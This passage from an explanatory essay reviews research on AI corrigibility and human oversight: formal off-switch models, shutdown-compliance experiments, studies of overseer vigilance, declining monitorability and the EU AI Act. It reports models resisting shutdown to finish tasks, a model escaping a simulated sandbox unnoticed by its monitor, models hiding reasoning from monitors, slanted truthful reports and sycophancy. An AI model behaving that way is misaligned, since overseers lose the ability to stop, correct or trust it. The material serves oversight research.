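Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University avoids this problem by making deference valuable in itself. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he adds messages from the AI to the game and gives the AI five separate utilities. The weights in this table are an example:

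| Utility | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 20 |
| $U_2$, switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | 15 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if all its statements are true, −1 otherwise | 10 |
| $U_4$, low impact | A penalty for changing other things, such as the power supply, compared with doing nothing | 8 |
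| $U_5$, task | Ordinary usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ | 1 |

The AI maximises the weighted sum. To keep a lower utility from outweighing a higher one, the weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$ have to satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c$ is the smallest impact penalty other than zero. The example weights satisfy all three if $B = 1$ and $|c| = 0.5$.

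Nayebi's main theorem covers a single round. An AI that maximises this sum always waits for the human, leaves the switch working, makes no false statements and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. The theorem holds whatever the human and the AI know and however irrational the human is.

In the file-deletion example, dividing the payoffs by 5 makes $B = 1$. Running legacy code without asking would then raise the average task utility by 0.15. But the AI would be acting alone half the time, which would cut the deference term from 20 to 0, so it always asks. It can also tell the user which code it has, so she agrees only when the code suits her computer. This gives an average payoff of 2 on the original scale, more than any plan without messages.

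The theorem follows fairly directly from the weights, since an AI that values deference most will defer. It depends mostly on the assumptions that the AI really has these utilities, that it maximises them perfectly, and that a truthful message with no impact is always available.

The exact wording of a utility can determine whether it has any effect. The 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* counted the switch as working if a stop request led to a shutdown state, but it defined shutdown states to include whatever followed a stop request. The switch therefore always counted as working, even if the AI carried on. The 2026 workshop version fixes this by requiring that the AI itself be off.

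The workshop version also penalises the AI for changing its own values or getting a human to change them. This prevents some tampering, but it could also discourage an AI from reporting a fault in its values, since people might then correct it. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI to help with alterations as well as shutdown, and Hudson's method at least allows changes of goal.

### Accepting every correction and still doing harm

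Nayebi uses two small examples to prove that corrigibility and benefit are independent. In the first, an AI disables its off switch and does something useful, which shows that benefit doesn't require corrigibility. The second shows that corrigibility doesn't guarantee benefit. Carrying on is worth −2 to the human and shutting down is worth −1. The AI waits, tells the truth and would stop if asked, but the human ends up at −2 because the overseer approves everything.

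This doesn't contradict Carey and Everitt's proof that every shutdown instructable policy benefits the human. Nayebi's example breaks two of their conditions. The overseer isn't vigilant, because he fails to ask for a shutdown that would leave him better off, and the situation isn't cautious, because shutdown is worth less than 0. Restoring the conditions one at a time shows that the guarantee needs both:

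| Overseer | Value of carrying on | Value of shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Vigilant | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Approves everything | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Vigilant | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's policy is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from the overseer and the value of a shutdown.

His design helps with vigilance by banning lies, but it can still allow silence and selective reports. The scheduling system's slanted report to the hospital manager, for example, contains no false sentence. Among the truthful messages with the least impact, the AI picks the one that best serves its task utility. This gives it a reason to inform the human if that utility matches her interests, but a reason to choose whichever truths will win her approval if the designers got the utility wrong. Nayebi replies that the low-impact term blocks misleading truths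 that lead to irreversible outcomes. It doesn't block those that lead to reversible outcomes, such as keeping a faulty system for another quarter.

### What happens when the utilities are slightly wrong?

A real AI would have to learn its utilities from data and would maximise them imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without permission, lies or has an avoidable impact:

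$$P(\text{failure}) \leq \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right).$$

The margins $\Delta$ measure by how much the weights satisfy the three conditions. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total utility.

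With the example weights, the margins are 10, 10 and 2, so the first bracket is 0.7. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.5%. But the weights turn an error of 0.01 in the deference utility alone into an error of 0.2 in the total, which raises the bound to 56% even if the AI plans perfectly. This is a worst case, but it shows that the guarantee is weak unless the learned utilities are very accurate.

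The paper's abstract describes the errors as mean-squared errors, which average over many situations. The theorem requires a limit on the error in *every* situation, which is a much stronger condition. A learned model can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare case, and people often need the switch in rare cases.

Nayebi extends the bound to many rounds and requires every new agent to inherit the five utilities. Here the conditions become very restrictive. Later rewards count less by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, and each margin has to exceed

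$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5).$$

The third margin is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is more than four times $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which means the AI gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the current one. The original goals in Hudson's grids used a $\gamma$ of 0.95. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can't satisfy the condition once $\gamma$ reaches 1/2, and suggests capping rewards to tighten the bound.

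The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is even weaker. As printed, it requires the task utility to reach its maximum in every round, and even then it allows no error. The single-round results don't have this problem.

Nayebi proposes ways to estimate each utility, such as using a language model's probability of producing a stop token to measure deference, but reports no experiments. In 2025 he called the framework "implementable". In the 2026 version, he calls it a complete formal solution within the off-switch game but says it isn't a turn-key solution for current language models.

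### What an algorithm can and cannot decide

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities, so Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check the AI afterwards. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every AI and environment, whether the AI will ever violate his conditions for corrigibility.

The reason is that, for any computer program, someone could build an AI that quietly runs the program and disables its own off switch if the program ever finishes. A perfect checker could tell whether this AI will misbehave, and therefore whether the program will finish. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

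The result rules out a universal checker, but people can still prove things about particular designs, as Nayebi does for his own. The result also assumes no time limit. If the checker looks only at a fixed number of steps, Nayebi states that a randomised algorithm can check whether the AI is safe reasonably fast, and can do so without revealing anything else about the AI's internal details to the auditor. He calls this a "decidable island". However, an AI that passes a check of 10,000 steps may disable its switch on the next one.

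Even within the time limit, the claim is probably too strong as printed, because it requires a safe AI to have exactly zero chance of a violation. An AI could guess the answer to a hard puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the puzzle has no answer. A fast safety test would therefore also reveal which puzzles have answers, and most computer scientists believe no fast method can do this for every puzzle. The claim is more plausible if the checker is allowed to miss extremely rare violations. A failure that happens once in a billion runs has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million trials.

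## Can anyone test whether a system in use meets these definitions?

The proofs so far concern agents whose policies and users are specified in advance. No one has specified the policy of a real system, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether the system obeys, whether its overseers ask it to stop when they should, and what the overseers would lose if it stopped. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test obedience better than the other two questions.

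### Sending stop requests

A researcher can test obedience by interrupting a working AI and telling it to stop. This is an intervention in Carey and Everitt's sense, because the researcher sends the request whether or not a real user would have.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, carried on 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions also told them to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions, because the experiment used a single harmless task and most of the resistance that persisted came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models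 by explaining the shutdown more clearly, so some of the apparent disobedience probably came from ambiguity about what the researchers wanted.

A model may also be unable to tell who sent a stop request. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore let each model check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. They took 50 items from each of three collections: software bugs to fix, tasks to do on a command line, and recorded conversations between developers and coding agents. They inserted a stop request at ten points in each item, in six wordings, and recorded how seven models responded, for a total of 63,000 tests.

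The seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of the bug-fix tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the developer-conversation tests. Four never exceeded 1.1% in any collection. But every model failed at least once, so none is obedient by the strict formula unless the scoring was wrong in those cases.

The failures vary in seriousness. In about 18% of the failures in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing a shutdown, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. But 61% of the failures in those conversations came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing the task first as their reason.

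Biyani and colleagues had also run a smaller version without the signature check. In a separate trial, they hid a stop request from no trusted source inside a file or search result that the model had to read. On the command-line jobs, the models behaved as follows:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with the check | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
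| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Obedience concerns only the principal's requests, so a model that ignores a request planted by someone else has not disobeyed. The formula assumes that the AI can tell genuine requests from fake ones. When requests carried no signature, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones and all but one of the fakes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of both. A developer who wants an obedient AI therefore has to give it a reliable way to recognise its principal, or strangers will be able to stop it too.

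These experiments measure the AI's response, which is $D_2$ in the shutdown problem, but obedience depends on $S$, whether the whole system has shut down. In the tests on bug fixes and command-line jobs, the models saw a recorded history and no commands ran, so there could be no copies or background processes. A full test would have to let the agent work, stop it, and then search for anything it had left running.

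### Requests that nobody has tried

One ignored request is enough to show that a system isn't obedient, but no number of successful stops can show that it is. Four of the models complied with all 3,000 requests that they received in the developer conversations. If a model fails with probability $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

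$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests. So we could be 95% confident that the failure rate in such conversations is below one in a thousand.

The tests weren't independent, though, because they came from only 50 conversations. If a model's behaviour depends mainly on the conversation it is in, $n$ is closer to 50 and the limit rises to 6%.

Either limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the sample. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 0.9% of the requests during bug fixes and 11.7% during command-line jobs, so a company that had tested it only on bug fixes would have underestimated the rate for command-line jobs by a factor of 13. A system also has to obey in situations that no tester has thought of. Inspecting the program doesn't solve this in general, because Nayebi proved that no algorithm can check every possible AI.

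A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked outside judges to guess which conversations were tests, and found that tests built from real developer sessions were significantly harder to recognise than tests built from benchmarks. This makes results from the developer-session tests more believable. But if a model obeyed only when it suspected a test, it would keep passing tests it recognised, and those passes would not show whether it obeys in use.

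### Do overseers notice when something is wrong?

Vigilance depends on people as well as on the AI. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it had a defect that the checks missed. Participants had to pass the checks before handing over the code, but they knew the checks covered only basic functionality.

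Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

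Seeing the agent fail didn't make people better overall at catching hidden defects. They caught 39% of those that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. A visible failure may have had a short-lived effect, since people caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately afterward, but only one of eleven when a task with correct code came in between. Those eleven cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

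The participants who missed a defect weren't necessarily failing to be vigilant in the formal sense. Vigilance depends on what someone can expect given their information, so it depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose that accepting correct code is worth 1, accepting defective code is worth −3 and rejecting it is worth 0. About half of the code that passed the checks in this experiment was defective, so accepting it for that reason alone was worth

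$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3) = -1,$$

and a vigilant person would have rejected it. With an agent whose passing code is defective only one time in a hundred, accepting it is worth $0.99(1) + 0.01(-3) = 0.96$. The same careless habit would then count as vigilance. A laboratory can measure how well people spot errors, but it can't certify them as vigilant overseers of a different system.

This also makes figures from real use hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. But most of the requests are probably safe, and a vigilant user would approve those. The approval rate doesn't show how many of the harmful requests users approve, which is what matters. Anthropic used the figure to justify making a more autonomous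 mode the default, and reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. People already seem to be giving up this kind of review. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent still more freedom without intervening much more often.

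*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a human ran with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. Other agents caught many of the rest by going through code and logs, while the human helped by checking whether the results made physical sense. A team can therefore have good oversight even when the human catches few errors, as long as the agents that check the work are reliable.

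Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising automation erodes the skills and attention that supervision requires. They say people stop reading what they approve and get less practice at the task they are supposed to judge. This is a position paper, and much of its support comes from research on older kinds of automation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

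### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system. They propose four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
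- *Self-control*: they can decide what to do and follow through.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly.

Causal power is close to obedience, since Sterz and colleagues exclude broken stop buttons and other "pseudo-options". It may also cover part of caution, because a working off switch is little help to someone like the owner whose firm has unreadable accounts.

The other three conditions explain why a person might or might not be vigilant. For example, someone monitoring driverless cars may know what to look for but lose concentration because nothing happens. Epistemic access is also a stricter requirement than vigilance, because Carey and Everitt judge the human by whatever information that person has, while Sterz and colleagues require the information to be good enough for the job.

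The conditions can affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less responsible for causing the crash, than those who had one. The conditions also come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, so an auditor using their framework would know what to examine but would have no threshold for passing a system.

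### What overseers can know about newer models

An overseer can't follow everything a fast agent does, so developers often have a second language model monitor it. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and flags anything that looks wrong. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

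The Chinese news story *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports some of the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take about 6 minutes. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning reveals less if the agent can do more of its reasoning unwritten. Recent models are also better at omitting particular things from their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

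In another test, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so it got out unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. The test shows what the model can do when told to escape, but gives little evidence of how often it would try in ordinary use.

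OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on training, though it describes its two measures as imperfect. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent.

This makes vigilance less useful to an overseer. If the monitor misses more of the harmful runs, she can't tell those runs apart from good ones and has to accept both or stop both. The formula doesn't count her as less vigilant, because the monitor's silence is the information she has.

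### Counting influence in real conversations

The AI itself can also affect an overseer's judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They had language models read and classify the conversations to protect users' privacy. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, list Anthropic as their affiliation.

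The models rated three kinds of *disempowerment potential* as absent, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. One group of users, for example, asked an AI to write all their messages in a romantic relationship and sent them mostly unchanged.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two kinds were rarer. Most of these cases involved the AI agreeing too readily with something the user already believed. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

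Besides potential for harm, Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which harm seemed to have happened, for example because the user acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found signs of actual false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never come back to mention it. The classification is also fairly rough. On a four-level scale, the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

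Sharma and colleagues deliberately measure what happens to a person in a situation, so their numbers don't estimate any of the formal measures of human control from Harms, Turner, and Heitzig and Potham, which concern what a person could bring about. Suppose a woman has an AI write all her messages to her estranged sister, sends them unchanged, and gets the reconciliation she wanted. The study could count this as disempowerment potential because she handed over a personal matter. But by Harms's definition her power may have gone up, because acting on her own values now gets her more of what she wants.

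Most of the formal measures depend on a comparison with something that didn't happen, such as what a user would have wanted without the AI or what would have happened if she had asked for something else. A transcript contains only what did happen, so to estimate the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different versions of a system, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion bots' farewells.

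Asking users whether they are happy is a poor substitute. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Users may like being agreed with, or they may sincerely want to hand over some decisions. In either case, a company that used approval to test for vigilance would give some of its best scores to conversations it should worry about.

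### What would stopping cost?

Caution is harder to test than obedience because the tester has to know how people would fare without the system. A company could switch the system off for a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with the rest. The result would depend on the length of the test. People can put off work for a day, but a month without the system would show whether they can still do the work themselves. The company would also need to set a neutral level, because testing caution means finding out whether people end up below that level, not just whether they miss the product.

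Most of the evidence concerns dependence, which is only one part of this harm. Sharma and colleagues also rated users' reliance on the AI. They found severe cases, in which people said they couldn't get through the day without it, in more than one conversation in 10,000. The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o showed how attached the protesters were, but nobody compared the changes in their lives with those of similar people who kept the model. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve people, one of whom said her coding skills were getting "rusty" because she had AI generate everything. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills they would need to take over.

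Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation instead, and don't count this as disempowerment. But under the caution requirement, it counts against the system if switching off the satellites would leave a ship lost at sea, even if the system had worked well until then. Having a spare chart and someone on board who can read it would make a shutdown less harmful without changing the navigation system, so people can sometimes satisfy caution by preparing for a shutdown.

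### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final text of the article with their own four conditions. The last column extends the comparison to the formal ones:

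| Overseers must be able to | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Nearest formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Epistemic access | Information needed for vigilance |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Epistemic access, self-control | Vigilance |
| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access | Information needed for vigilance |
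| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control | Obedience, extended beyond shutdown |
| Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power, self-control | Obedience and part of caution |

In some ways the law requires more than shutdown instructability, which requires neither an explanation of the output nor a way to reverse a single decision. But the law requires only that people be *able* to interpret the output and reverse decisions, "as appropriate and proportionate". Another article, Article 26, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article guarantees that an overseer will stop the system when she should.

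The article's list also leaves out most of what caution covers. Requiring a "safe state" rules out a robot that drops its load when stopped, but a scheduling system could halt safely and still leave a hospital unable to schedule operations because its staff have forgotten how. The list doesn't mention copies or successors, or an AI that talks its overseer out of intervening. The duty to watch for over-reliance might help against such persuasion, although it concerns the overseer's own habits more than what the AI does.

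The requirements don't apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for hiring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

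The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before they have to comply. Sterz and colleagues had warned that Article 14 is too vague to tell the organisations writing those standards what counts as effective oversight. A standard could now require figures on stopping a system and noticing its mistakes, such as how many authenticated stop requests the system ignored and how many planted errors its overseers caught. Somebody would still have to decide which numbers are good enough, and courts may have to do so case by case.
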